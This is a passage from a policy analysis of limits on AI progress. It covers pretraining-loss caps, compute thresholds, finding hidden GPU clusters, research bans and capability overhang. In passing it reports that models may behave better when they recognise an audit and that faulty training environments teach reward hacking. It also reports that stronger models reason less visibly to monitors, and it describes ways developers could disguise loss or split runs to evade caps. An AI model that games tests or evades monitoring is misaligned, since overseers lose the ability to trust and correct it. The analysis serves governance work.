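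Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to the leading closed models, especially once a limit is in force. The developers in the data could improve pretraining and post-training together. Under a cap on loss, post-training and longer reasoning would be the only ways left to improve a model, so companies would move staff and chips into them. Progress at a fixed loss would probably be faster than 6.9 points a year.

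The sample also contains only reasoning models, so it leaves out the jump that came when developers first introduced reasoning. The three Claude Sonnet models in the table above show how large such gains can be. From June 2024 to February 2025, their scores rose by 10.5 points at the same loss, or almost 16 points a year. Anthropic's index isn't identical to the one Ivanov used, and there are only three models, but another invention like reasoning would make a loss cap much weaker than the 52% figure implies.

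The open-weight figure could also be too high for closed models. Developers of open models can speed up post-training by distilling stronger closed models, which the leading company can't do. There isn't enough data to tell which effect is larger.

### Manipulation and auditors

Kaplan also objects that developers could easily make their loss look worse than it is. To appear less capable under a capability limit, a company has to make its product worse or lie about it. But customers don't pay for a low pretraining loss, so a company can let its loss rise and lose almost nothing, as long as reinforcement learning still produces a good model. The company might not even intend to cheat, because ordinary technical choices in training affect the measured loss, and a limit would give engineers a reason to prefer the choices that raise it.

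Larsen and colleagues give an absurd example of the problem. A model that never produces the letter Z gives every word containing Z a probability of zero, so its loss is infinite even though it could be extremely capable. That trick would be easy to notice, but subtler versions could be hard to spot. Larsen and colleagues conclude that a loss limit needs either good faith from the companies or competent technical auditors.

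The auditors would read the training code and examine the data. They might also train the model briefly to see whether its loss dropped quickly, which would suggest that the developer had hidden some of its ability. Such audits, like checks on a developer's efficiency gain, would fit MIRI's draft treaty more easily than the American reporting laws.

The auditors would sometimes have to decide whether a developer had cheated. Developers may have legitimate reasons to train a model to predict several tokens at once, or to fill in missing words instead of predicting the next one. Such a model's loss on ordinary next-token prediction would be higher than its abilities suggest. A rule could require all developers to use the same training objective for the test, but that might force them to retrain part of the model.

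Davidmanheim thinks pretraining loss is still harder to manipulate than most other plausible measures. That is probably true when the alternative is a benchmark that developers can train for directly, but a cap reverses the usual incentive by giving companies a reason to make their models look worse. Evaluators have years of experience detecting inflated benchmark scores, but much less detecting deliberately lowered ones.

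### Whether a loss limit would make training riskier

Kaplan's last objection concerns safety. If pretraining stopped at a fixed loss, companies would train smaller, cheaper base models harder with reinforcement learning. Some might move next-token prediction into the reinforcement learning stage, where the limit wouldn't apply. Anthropic runs thousands of training environments, and a mistake in how one gives rewards can teach a model to pursue high scores in ways nobody intended. The company links some recent incidents of misbehaviour to faulty environments.

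Anthropic supports this with audit results for four models that went through the same post-training process. Lower scores mean less misaligned behaviour, and the models with stronger pretraining did better: Haiku 5.5 scored 3.19, Sonnet 5.5 3.10, Opus 5.5 2.79 and Fable 5.2 2.67. Kaplan acknowledges that this evidence is preliminary. Fable 5.2 was also the most likely to recognise that it was being tested, so its score may be low partly because it behaved better during audits. Results for four models from one company can't show how a small model would behave after much heavier reinforcement learning, which a loss limit would encourage.

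Stronger pretraining can also make models harder to monitor. OpenAI found that as loss falls, models can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning, which leaves less for monitors to read. This is a large part of why Pachocki wants to limit loss. Kaplan accepts the finding but argues that the models used as monitors also improve with pretraining, and he judges it more dangerous to restrict pretraining while leaving reinforcement learning unrestricted. Both companies' evidence suggests restricting the two stages together, which a limit on loss can't do.

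Kaplan therefore proposes to keep loss as an early warning and add measures of the finished model. Companies would track a combined capability score such as ECI, test whether models can evade monitoring, and record how much AI is speeding up their research and how involved people remain in it. Evaluators inside the companies, with access similar to employees', would test the strongest unreleased models. Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to admitting such evaluators. Companies might also wait a set number of days after training a new frontier model before using it for AI research, to leave time for the tests.

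A combined score would cover the gains that a loss limit misses, but it gives up the main attraction of Pachocki's idea. It depends on benchmarks that become less useful over time and on choices about how much effort to put into drawing out a model's abilities during testing. It also comes later, because it requires a model that has already gone through at least some reinforcement learning, whereas inspectors can stop a pretraining run before it reaches the loss limit.

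Larsen and colleagues, who work at the AI Futures Project, considered a simple version of OpenAI's proposal in which companies agree not to train models with a lower loss for at least the next few months. They think this would be good, but not as good as other ways of slowing AI down. They find it plausible that post-training alone could turn existing base models into an AI researcher better than any human, which could then build even more capable systems despite the limit. Unused algorithmic progress would also accumulate while the limit was in force.

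Larsen and colleagues think these problems make the limit incomplete but not harmful. Companies could adopt a first standard, have a reasonable third party judge compliance, amend the standard when they discovered manipulation, and add restrictions on post-training later. This argument is persuasive if a loss limit leads to further rules. It would be less persuasive if companies treated the limit as sufficient and governments stopped asking for anything else. Larsen and colleagues mention this risk but consider it smaller than the benefit.

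### What a regulator can adjust without evaluations

A loss limit accounts for better pretraining more accurately than any yearly factor. But to hold ability constant, a regulator would have to raise the loss limit as post-training improves, so that developers stop pretraining earlier and leave room for the ability that post-training adds.

GPT-4.5 scored 10 points more than GPT-4o, and its loss was 0.028 lower. At that ratio, offsetting Ivanov's 6.9 points a year would require raising the limit by about 0.02 a year, from 0.70 to 0.72 after one year and 0.74 after two. This rough calculation relies on benchmark scores for both the ratio and Ivanov's figure, and the ratio varies so much between models that the regulator would have to keep measuring it.

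This correction can be made with fairly modest testing. Ivanov used published ECI scores and measured only the losses, so a regulator could repeat the study each year without running benchmarks itself. A sample of models is enough because the regulator is correcting a general limit, not deciding whether a particular model is safe.

A government that wanted to avoid evaluations altogether could limit both the loss after pretraining and the compute used for reinforcement learning, so that companies could not get around one limit by moving their chips to the other stage. However, the limit on reinforcement learning would weaken as the methods became more efficient, as a fixed limit on training compute does. Reinforcement learning has no equivalent of pretraining loss that would adjust the limit automatically, so someone would have to estimate the rate of improvement from test scores.

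Choosing the dangerous level is harder without evaluations. General benchmarks aren't enough, so a regulator needs tests of specific skills, such as attacking computer networks or helping to make weapons, and even these measure only existing models. A regulator could instead decide that AI should advance no further for now and set the limit at the current frontier. Larsen and colleagues favour slowing down immediately because they consider present safety methods and security inadequate, whatever the next model can do. A government that agrees with them can set its first loss limit without testing what models can do.

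Lifting a limit that began without evaluations would still require evidence. Pachocki's milestone concerns how well people can monitor AI systems, so checking it means testing the monitors on capable models. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, doubts that anyone will soon find strong evidence that it is safe to resume. If he is right, the limit would stay in place until governments either produced convincing evaluations or decided to go ahead without them.

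## Counting who must be watched as the limit falls

As a regulator lowers a compute limit to keep up with better algorithms, it has more developers to supervise, and their machines become smaller and easier to hide. A limit of 10²⁶ FLOP affects a small number of very rich companies, while a limit of 10²² FLOP affects anyone who can spend about $14,000 on computing.

### Chips, hours and dollars

An H100 running at 40% of its peak speed performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP/s, or 1.44 × 10¹⁸ FLOP an hour. Dividing a limit by that hourly figure gives the chip-hours needed to reach it. The costs in the table assume an H100 rents for $2 an hour.

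| Limit (FLOP) | Chip-hours | H100s for a 30-day run | Rental cost | Who could pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ | 69 million | 96,000 | $139 million | The largest AI companies |
| 10²⁵ | 6.9 million | 9,600 | $14 million | Large firms and well-funded start-ups |
| 10²⁴ | 694,000 | 960 | $1.4 million | Many start-ups, a few universities |
| 10²³ | 69,000 | 96 | $139,000 | A research group with a good grant |
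| 10²² | 6,900 | 10 | $14,000 | A university laboratory, some individuals |
| 10²¹ | 690 | 1 | $1,400 | Hobbyists |
| 10²⁰ | 69 | 1, for three days | $140 | Almost anyone |

The assumed price is consistent with the purchase price of the chips. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) estimates that an H100 costs $24,000 to $48,000, including its share of the server and network. Over four years of constant use, that comes to between $0.70 and $1.40 an hour, excluding electricity, buildings and profit. Heim and Koessler's estimate of $7 million for 10²⁵ FLOP is half the figure in the table, but it covers only the chips.

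These costs are for one successful run. A developer also pays for staff, data and failed experiments, so a start-up might need several times $1.4 million to produce a good model with 10²⁴ FLOP. Someone who copied a published recipe would need much less.

At the speed used in the table, 16 H100s would need 18 days to perform 10²² FLOP, rather than the week in MIRI's estimate. Scher and colleagues assume that the chips calculate with 8-bit numbers, which doubles their peak speed, and achieve half of that peak, or about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s per chip. An inspector estimating how quickly someone could finish an illegal run should use the higher speed, because the draft agreement counts 8-bit operations in full.

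### Forecasts of how many models exceed a threshold

Kumar and Manning forecast the number of released models by projecting the world's total AI compute, which they expect to grow about 4.1-fold a year. They assign 40% of it to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. They divide that share among models of different sizes in roughly the same proportions as developers did from 2017 to 2023. The table gives their median forecasts, with 90% intervals in brackets.

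| Threshold (FLOP) | Models by end of 2026 | Models by end of 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ | 77 (51 to 119) | 165 (103 to 306) |
| 10²⁶ | 24 (12 to 38) | 81 (45 to 148) |
| 10²⁷ | 2 (0 to 5) | 27 (9 to 56) |

Epoch AI instead starts by estimating the size of the largest training run from the money a company might invest in one cluster, the computing speed each dollar buys and the length of the run. It then uses the pattern since 2010 to estimate how far below it the other models fall. In the median scenario, the largest cluster costs $200 billion in 2030. Epoch AI first assumed $300 billion, but lowered the figure after calculating how much electricity all the training runs would need.

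Epoch AI's median scenario has about 30 models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027, 80 by 2028 and more than 200 by 2030. The 2030 figure is about 60 with slower investment and about 500 with faster investment. Kumar and Manning's forecast is nearly the same as Epoch AI's for the end of 2026, but their range for the end of 2027 is 27 to 81, which puts Epoch AI's figure of 80 near the top.

Kumar and Manning also applied their method to the years 2020 through 2023, and every observed count fell within their 90% intervals. This is a weak test, because they had fitted the method to data that included those years. The intervals were also wide, with the one for models above 10²³ FLOP in 2023 running from 36 to 128.

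By around the middle of 2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 publicly disclosed models trained with at least 10²⁵ FLOP. Kumar and Manning had forecast 45 by the end of that year, with an interval of 32 to 64, so the count had reached the bottom of the range months before the year ended. Only two public models exceeded 10²⁶ FLOP in April 2025, and the forecast for December was seven.

The forecasts of how many models will exceed 10²⁶ FLOP may be too high. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes reports that companies were no longer getting enough from larger pretraining runs, and Anthropic has since disclosed that most of its 2026 models took less than 10²⁶ FLOP each. A short list of models above the threshold would mean that developers had become more efficient, which would give the regulator more reason to examine models below it.

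### Developers missing from the counts

Both forecasts rely on Epoch AI's database of notable models. A model qualifies if it has more than 1,000 citations, cost more than $1 million to train, has more than a million monthly users, set a performance record or has clear historical importance. Almost every model near the frontier qualifies on cost alone, but a model trained with 10²² FLOP costs about $14,000 to train and qualifies only if it becomes well known.

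In May 2025 Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models that had probably been trained with more than 10²³ FLOP. Only 156 of them were notable, and only 84 of those had a compute estimate. A forecast based on those 84 would miss about three-quarters of the known models.

Kumar and Manning's method has the same weakness. They give each size class about a tenth as much compute as the class ten times larger, which implies roughly equal numbers of models in every class. Small models are surely more common than large ones, though the numbers may be roughly equal among famous models. Kumar and Manning acknowledge that their median forecasts are probably too low, especially for models far below the frontier.

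The number of known models trained with more than 10²³ FLOP has also grown quickly. *Tracking large-scale AI models* (Rahman, Owen and You, 2024) listed 81 confirmed models from 18 countries and 86 possible ones in April 2024. By October, Epoch AI's *Large-Scale AI Models* (2024) listed 127 confirmed and 94 probable models. The total almost doubled in the 14 months to May 2025, although some of the increase may come from better searching. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* sets the cutoff for large-scale models at 10²³ FLOP, ten times MIRI's monitoring threshold, so the list leaves out most of the runs that MIRI's inspectors would have to approve.

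The counting rules leave out some developers. Epoch AI counts DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 as one model because DeepSeek made R1 by training V3 further. A law that covers modified models might count them separately, along with every modified version that other companies make. Models that companies use only internally are missing from the count.

A count of models is even less useful for enforcing a cap. Someone who breaks the cap won't publish the result, and most of the people who could break it will never try. The regulator has to watch everyone with enough hardware for an illegal run, even if they have never trained a model.

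### How efficiency helps both small and large developers

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) separates two effects of cheaper training, which comes from better algorithms and cheaper chips. The access effect is that more people can afford to reach a given level of performance, and the performance effect is that everyone gets a better model for the same money. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test, cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

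Suppose a dangerous ability takes 10²⁶ FLOP to produce today and algorithms become three times as efficient each year. A large company can afford 10²⁶ FLOP, a start-up 10²⁴ and a university laboratory 10²², and none of them increases its compute. The company can produce the ability now, the start-up in 4.2 years and the laboratory in 8.4 years. But by the time the start-up can produce it, the company's 10²⁶ FLOP will achieve what would take 10²⁸ FLOP today.

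Leading AI developers also spend more each year. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023. Lee (2025), in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that one Microsoft site could complete 23 training runs the size of GPT-4's every month.

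Pilz and colleagues conclude that the largest developers will usually discover dangerous abilities first. Governments can therefore address the most severe risks, at least for a time, by supervising a few companies. Governments can also prepare before other developers catch up, for example by screening orders for synthetic DNA or having the leading companies build defensive tools. Others will take longer to catch up if the leaders keep their methods secret, but can do so immediately if a leader publishes its model's weights.

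This argument supports a tiered system like the one in *Certified Safe*, in which only the lower threshold has to fall as algorithms improve.

If the cap falls at the same rate as algorithms improve, the best lawful model stays equally capable each year, so the leaders no longer gain capability from better algorithms (the performance effect). Smaller developers still need less compute each year to reach a given capability (the access effect), so they eventually catch up. Pilz and colleagues describe similar catching up in fields where performance has a natural ceiling, such as recognising handwritten digits, and a cap would create a ceiling by law.

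The cap would also weaken one of their proposed defences, in which leading companies use their better models to find security flaws before others exploit them with weaker models. Under a cap, the leaders' models would be no better than anyone else's lawful models, and worse than a rule-breaking developer's. The leaders could still run many more copies, and in fields that favour the attacker, such as biotechnology, a better model might not have helped much. But a government with a falling cap would depend more on catching violators.

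### Finding the machines

Large data centres are hard to hide. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts, and *How to Catch a GPU* cites an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres of at least that size worldwide. The same source estimates that 10,000 to 30,000 are above 0.1 megawatts, enough for 100 H100s. Lowering the threshold for monitoring from 10,000 chips to 100 would mean checking at least seven times as many sites, and perhaps 90 times as many.

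Smaller sites also look more ordinary. At 10,000 H100s, a data centre needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, which are unusual on a building of its size. At 1,000, it can use the same air-cooled units as a hospital or supermarket. At 100, the whole cluster fits in a 12-metre container and uses about as much electricity as a medium-sized business, of which there are millions. In one test, a program that searched satellite images for data centres found every site above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones.

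Records can fill some of the gap. *How to Catch a GPU* reports that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Better records would probably account for many of the rest, leaving about a million untraced, enough for 62,500 clusters of 16 chips.

Smuggled chips are harder to trace. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* describes trade data consistent with more than $3 billion worth of chips being smuggled into China through Malaysia. That would be about 60,000 to 125,000 H100s at $24,000 to $48,000 each. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and a million into China altogether.

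Scher and colleagues give a timetable for registering existing clusters, largest first, after their agreement takes effect. The table compares this timetable with the time each cluster would need for a run, at their assumed speed.

| H100s in the cluster | Days to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Days to reach 10²² FLOP | When authorities register it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.2 | 0.01 | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 | 0.1 | Day 10 |
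| 100 | 117 | 1.2 | Day 100 |
| 16 | 731 | 7.3 | Year 2 |
| 1 | 11,691 | 117 | Never |

If runs above 10²⁴ FLOP were banned, authorities would register each of the larger clusters at about the time it could complete its first illegal run. If the limit were 10²² FLOP, a hidden cluster of 100 H100s could complete about 85 illegal runs before day 100. Authorities enforcing the lower limit would therefore have to search much faster, even though the machines would be much harder to find. A government that expects to lower its limit could reduce this problem by registering small clusters while the limit is still high.

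Monitoring known chips depends less on the limit. Inspectors can watch or switch off a registered data centre at any limit, although the cost rises with the number of sites. Governments can also track new chips from the factory because, according to *How to Catch a GPU*, a handful of companies control the essential steps in making them. Hidden chips that their owners already have are the hardest to control.

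### When training fits on machines no one can watch

Barnett argues that governing AI through compute would probably become infeasible if a single consumer graphics card could train a catastrophically dangerous model. Long before that, regulators would lose track of small clusters.

A limit that falls in step with algorithmic progress drops from 10²⁴ to 10²² FLOP in the time that progress takes to use up a hundredfold safety margin. The largest cluster that people may own without monitoring has to shrink at the same rate, because as the limit falls, a smaller cluster can complete a forbidden run in the same time. MIRI's draft sets the largest unmonitored cluster at 16 H100s.

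| Efficiency factor | Limit falls from 10²⁴ to 10²² FLOP | Limit falls from 10²⁴ to 10²¹ FLOP | Unmonitored cluster shrinks from 16 H100s to one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.2 years | 6.3 years | 2.5 years |
| 10 | 2 years | 3 years | 1.2 years |
| 60 | 1.1 years | 1.7 years | 8 months |

The last column is the most worrying. Scher and colleagues don't expect authorities ever to register every H100, but at Epoch AI's best guess of a factor of 10 a year, the rules would have to cover single chips after little more than a year. Scher and colleagues already consider a limit of 16 chips hard to enforce and say it might have to fall to 8, which would use up a quarter of that time.

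Consumer hardware becomes relevant at around 10²¹ FLOP. A graphics card running at 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, a quarter of the H100's useful speed, would take more than three years to perform 10²² FLOP but less than four months to perform 10²¹. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers and consider it morally undesirable to try. A sensible minimum for a compute limit is therefore between 10²¹ and 10²² FLOP.

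Faster chips could bring that point closer. Epoch AI expects leading chips to become about 1.4 times as fast each year, so the same training run would need fewer of them. If algorithmic efficiency also tripled each year, the number of new chips needed to reach a given ability would fall a hundredfold in 3.2 years, instead of the 4.2 years it would take if only algorithms improved. Governments could limit this effect by sending all new AI chips to monitored sites.

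Distributed training is harder to control. Developers could split a forbidden run across many small, lawful clusters connected over the internet. To prevent this, MIRI's draft would limit the total memory of an unmonitored cluster to 1,280 gigabytes and treat machines with fast connections between them as one cluster. Barnett suggests internet providers could also look for suspicious data transfers, but a skilled developer might disguise them.

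Gundlach and colleagues' experiments suggest that small training runs gain less from new algorithms than large ones do. If so, the limit may never need to fall far enough to cover small clusters. Before extending the rules to those clusters, a regulator should check that training runs of that size can reproduce the ability it fears.

### The burden on regulators and developers

Under a reporting threshold, the regulator mainly needs more staff. The European Commission's evaluation unit had 36 people when the Commission's enforcement powers began. If there are 165 models above 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028, as Kumar and Manning's median forecast predicts, each person would have between four and five models, though some would be outside the law because developers released them only in other countries or before the rules applied. If the threshold had been 10²³ FLOP in May 2025, each person would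 have had nine, even counting only the models Epoch AI knew about.

A monitored run under MIRI's draft takes far more work, because American and Chinese inspectors have to approve it on site. Officials can also ask for copies of the model during training. This oversight is a large but bearable expense for a run near the 10²⁴ FLOP ban, since the run itself costs over $1 million. If the ban fell to 10²² FLOP and monitoring still began at a hundredth of the ban, inspectors would have to travel to approve runs that cost as little as $140.

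The loss of privacy also grows as the limit falls. Training data may include medical records, bank details or trade secrets, so the draft requires a log of who views the data and bars inspectors from removing storage devices. The search for hidden clusters would use informers, sting operations, sales and electricity records, and interviews with technicians. These methods mostly affect companies when only large clusters can reach the limit, but they also affect universities, small firms and some private homes when 16 chips can reach it in a week. Scher and colleagues accept that a government could abuse such powers and propose narrow legal authority and multilateral control as safeguards.

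A low limit would catch research that has little to do with general-purpose AI. Pilz and colleagues note that AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took only about 10²⁰ FLOP to train. They also warn that small specialised models could help people develop biological weapons. But a regulator can't identify the dangerous models from their training compute, so a ban at that level would stop useful biology research too.

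### Tiers, exemptions and watching clusters

Tiers are the simplest way to reduce the burden of a reporting law, and Kumar and Manning also suggest lighter duties for less risky models, or excluding some models. If a developer only had to register a run of 10²³ FLOP, this would take a research group a few hours, and the regulator could choose unusual cases to examine more closely. Tiers help a cap less because they can reduce the paperwork for lawful runs but not the number of people who might break the ban.

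Exemptions help with ordinary research. MIRI's draft allows exceptions for medicine and similar uses, and these can include a presumption of approval for runs large enough to need monitoring. But a developer could describe a general-purpose model as a medical one, and an inspector would have to look at the training data to check. The exemption would therefore save the researcher time but wouldn't protect patients' privacy.

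Watching clusters instead of training runs does the most to reduce the number of parties inspectors must watch. A data centre stays in one place and may serve thousands of customers, so inspectors can supervise the building without visiting each developer. MIRI's limit of 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 to buy in 2025, leaves out nearly all individuals. At $2 an hour per chip, anyone with about $5,400 could rent 16 for a week, but the chips would usually be in a large data centre that inspectors already monitored. The cloud company could identify its customers and stop a forbidden run.

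Under MIRI's draft, owners of small clusters could keep ownership of their chips but would have to move them to a monitored site and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. Governments could offer compensation or cheap electricity in return. A hospital that can't let its records leave the building might need an exemption with its own inspections.

Barnett recommends that governments start by restricting small buyers' direct purchases of AI chips and promoting cloud access instead. Researchers would lose little if cloud prices stayed reasonable, though they would depend more on a few large companies. Restricting sales would also be much easier than collecting the chips later, and would let a government lower its limit further before it had to search for small clusters.

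## Slowing algorithmic progress so the limit need not fall as far

Regulators have to watch small clusters only because algorithms keep improving, so a government could try to slow that improvement. Suppose a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP falls in step with algorithmic efficiency. If efficiency triples each year, the limit reaches 10²² FLOP after 4.2 years. If efficiency grows by 50% a year, this takes about 11 years, and at 20% a year, about 25. MIRI wants a halt that could last for decades, so its plan depends heavily on how fast algorithms improve.

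### Whether a cap slows research by itself

Researchers need compute to test new methods, so a cap on compute might slow their work without any further rule. To check this, Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, listed 36 pretraining innovations that went into two openly documented models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, or their predecessors. Barnett estimated the compute behind each innovation from the experiments in the original papers. By this estimate, all the models that the Transformer's inventors trained for their 2017 paper took a total of only 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, on one machine with eight chips.

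| Innovation | Purpose | Compute for the experiments (FLOP) | Speed of the hardware (trillion FLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding | Divides text into tokens | 9 × 10¹⁸ | 23 |
| Transformer | Processes a passage in parallel | 4 × 10¹⁹ | 85 |
| RMSNorm | Keeps values inside the network stable | 1.4 × 10²⁰ | 149 |
| FlashAttention | Reduces slow memory transfers | 6.2 × 10²⁰ | 2,540 |
| ZeRO | Spreads a model's training across many chips | Negligible | 50,000 |

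Nine of the 36 innovations took a negligible number of operations to develop. Several of these are faster ways to do the same mathematics, so their inventors had to show that the methods worked on many chips but didn't have to train a whole model. A cap on operations would not have stopped these innovations, though a limit on hardware might have.

Barnett then asked how many of the innovations would have fit under a compute cap. About half would have fit if each research project could have used no more compute than OpenAI used to train GPT-2, a model from 2019, and about half would have fit under a limit of 8 H100s per project. Barnett concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. The treaty proposals would constrain researchers even less than these hypothetical caps, because the proposals limit each training run, while Barnett counted all the experiments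 in a paper together.

However, research is becoming more expensive. Among innovations that needed a meaningful amount of compute, the amount grew about 2.5-fold a year, much faster than chips became cheaper. If the trend continues to 2028, the median innovation of this kind will take 10²⁴ FLOP, and the median hardware will be equivalent to about 1,000 H100s. Barnett thinks caps at those levels might slow progress. But the trend reflects how much compute researchers use when they have plenty, and they may need less.

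The study may overstate or understate how much a cap would have slowed progress. It leaves out failed experiments and many later tests at full size, so a cap could have blocked more innovations than the study counted. But researchers with less compute would have stopped weak experiments earlier and looked for methods that suit small models, so a cap could also have blocked fewer. The study omits post-training and whatever OpenAI, Anthropic and Google kept secret. It also gives every innovation equal weight, so a cap that blocked half of them could have blocked much more or much less than half of the progress.

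A cap can also reduce how much compute an innovation saves after someone has found it. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* draws this conclusion from the experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, in which the largest savings grew with the size of the run. The estimated efficiency gain from 2017 to 2025 was about 21,400-fold if training runs grew as they did, but only 155-fold if they stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP. The compute needed for the same performance halves about every 7 months in the first case and every 13 months in the second. A limit that followed these rates would fall from 10²⁴ to 10²² FLOP in about four years in the first case and about seven in the second. Almost all of the 155-fold gain came from the switch to the Transformer, which developers can't make again.

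These findings are compatible with Barnett's, because researchers could invent a method under a strict cap and still gain little from it. Forethought therefore considers a hard cap more effective than MIRI assumed, and a research ban less necessary. It also warns that the past may not predict the future well, since different methods may become available at different scales. A cap of 10²⁴ FLOP is a million times higher than the level in its calculation, so the 13-month halving time may not apply at that cap.

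In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) expects scale to matter less for recent progress. AI companies probably measure their gains every few months, and training runs don't grow much in that time, so larger runs can explain only a small part of each measured gain. Davidson was writing about whether AI systems could improve themselves rapidly without more chips, but if the argument is right, a cap would also slow progress by less than Forethought's figures imply.

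### The research ban in MIRI's draft

Scher and colleagues would cap compute, but to slow research their draft would also ban work that makes AI more capable at a given amount of compute. They expect ordinary progress to make small clusters dangerous eventually, and they worry that a single invention could do so with little warning. Some researchers are pursuing alternatives to deep learning, the approach behind today's models, and a successful one might need far less compute.

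Article VIII of the draft would restrict research on better methods for training general-purpose AI if they would significantly raise its abilities or dramatically reduce the compute it needs. It would also restrict research on ways to train a model across scattered sites or otherwise evade the compute limits. The remaining restrictions are on designing faster or more efficient AI chips and improving how factories make them. A data centre with more efficient chips uses less electricity, so inspectors would find it harder to detect. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery or climate models, would remain legal as long as it didn't advance general abilities.

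A Research Controls division in the coalition's technical body would decide which restricted projects are prohibited and which may continue under monitoring. Every member country would send a representative. The division would answer researchers' questions about the boundary between the two categories and could move it as the field changed. Governments would have to prevent prohibited research on their territory and could not fund, host, teach or publish it.

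Under Article IX, each country would set up an agency to keep in contact with researchers in neighbouring fields, penalise violations and receive reports of accidental discoveries. American and Chinese officials could interview researchers and track where they worked. They could also place auditors in organisations whose projects were hard to distinguish from banned ones.

This is feasible only if there are few people to watch. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to building the most advanced models. About 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and millions or tens of millions have at least basic technical knowledge. An agency could know the first group individually, but not everyone who might improve an algorithm at home. For the rest, it would depend on informers and on most researchers'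 wish to keep a legal career.

Financial incentives could help slow algorithmic progress. In 1994, the International Science and Technology Center began supporting peaceful work for former Soviet nuclear scientists, so that they would have less reason to sell their knowledge. Scher and colleagues suggest similar incentives for AI researchers who lose their jobs because of the agreement.

When a developer asked to train a model with between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, inspectors could also require it to use methods from an approved list. An unfamiliar method in the code would be evidence of illegal research. This would make a secret discovery less useful to anyone training at a monitored site. Nobody would inspect runs below 10²² FLOP, so the ban would be weakest for methods that work well in small runs.

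### What happens when a limit is lifted

If researchers keep working while a limit holds AI ability constant, their discoveries accumulate unused, and this overhang allows a sudden advance when the limit ends. Suppose a company trains its best model with 10²⁵ FLOP, and a government then sets a limit at that level and lowers it as algorithms improve. If efficiency triples each year, the largest lawful run two years later is 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP and produces a model about as capable as the first. If the government then lifts the limit, the company can return to 10²⁵ FLOP with methods nine times as efficient. If it has also bought enough chips for a run 16 times that size, its effective compute can be 144 times that of the first run.

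| Yearly efficiency factor while the limit is in force | Limit after two years (FLOP) | Rise in effective compute with the original budget | Rise with 16 times the budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | 9 | 144 |
| 1.5 | 4.4 × 10²⁴ | 2.3 | 36 |
| 1 | 10²⁵ | 1 | 16 |

The company now makes the 144-fold gain in the few months that one training run takes, rather than gradually over the two years as it would have without a limit. Even if research stopped completely, extra chips would still allow a 16-fold jump, as the bottom row shows. MIRI's draft would let its Executive Council cap yearly chip production so that no member could stockpile the means for a rapid breakout.

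Faster progress makes the overhang much larger. At the median rate of 16× a year in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, the ninefold gain in the first row would become 256-fold. That rate measures catch-up progress, so the leaders' own unused gains would probably be smaller. But methods that work best in large runs would show their full value only after the limit ended.

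A cap that stays at 10²⁵ FLOP leaves less algorithmic progress unused than a falling cap, because developers can apply each improvement immediately, but their models then become more capable every year. A government that wants to hold capability constant has to accept some overhang or slow algorithmic research as well.

Lorica reports that Anthropic, responding to OpenAI's proposed limit on pretraining loss, pointed out that companies could use the time under the limit to find better training methods. Larsen and colleagues add that a rival could steal these methods while the limit was still in force. A company that broke the rules could also quickly return close to the original trend.

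They still think the delay can be worthwhile. An overhang makes a limit harmful overall only if the faster progress afterwards does more damage than the extra time prevents. In the example, society gets two years in which AI is no more capable than at the start. Governments could use that time to improve security, and researchers could look for better ways of controlling AI. The gain disappears if nobody uses the time, or if a less careful developer takes the lead. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, calls it a "blunder" to halt AI and then resume from a worse position, and prefers a speed that governments can adjust.

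Governments could avoid most of the jump by lifting the limit in stages. If they let effective compute double every three months, the 144-fold rise would take almost 22 months. They might also keep the limit permanently, and then nobody could lawfully use the stored progress.

Larsen and colleagues would strongly prefer a loss limit that also restricted the accumulation of unused methods. They suggest limiting both the largest pretraining runs and algorithmic progress in pretraining. This would be narrower than MIRI's ban because companies could continue to improve post-training. An auditor could measure algorithmic progress every few months with small comparison runs like those that can measure effective compute, though they would have the same weaknesses here. If the runs showed efficiency rising faster than the rules allowed, the company would have to stop some of its research.

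### Limiting the compute spent on research

A government could limit the computing power that companies use to look for algorithmic discoveries, instead of banning particular ones. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that AI companies move most of their compute from improving models to serving customers and doing safety research. They estimate that capping capabilities research at 15% of compute, starting in January 2027, would delay an intelligence explosion (a period in which AI systems rapidly build more capable successors) by about a year.

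In the proposal's illustration of a company today, capabilities research takes 64% of compute and serving customers takes 19%. Under a slightly looser cap of 20%, the share for serving customers grows to 51%. The company can still earn money from its chips, which makes the proposal easier to accept than an order to switch them off.

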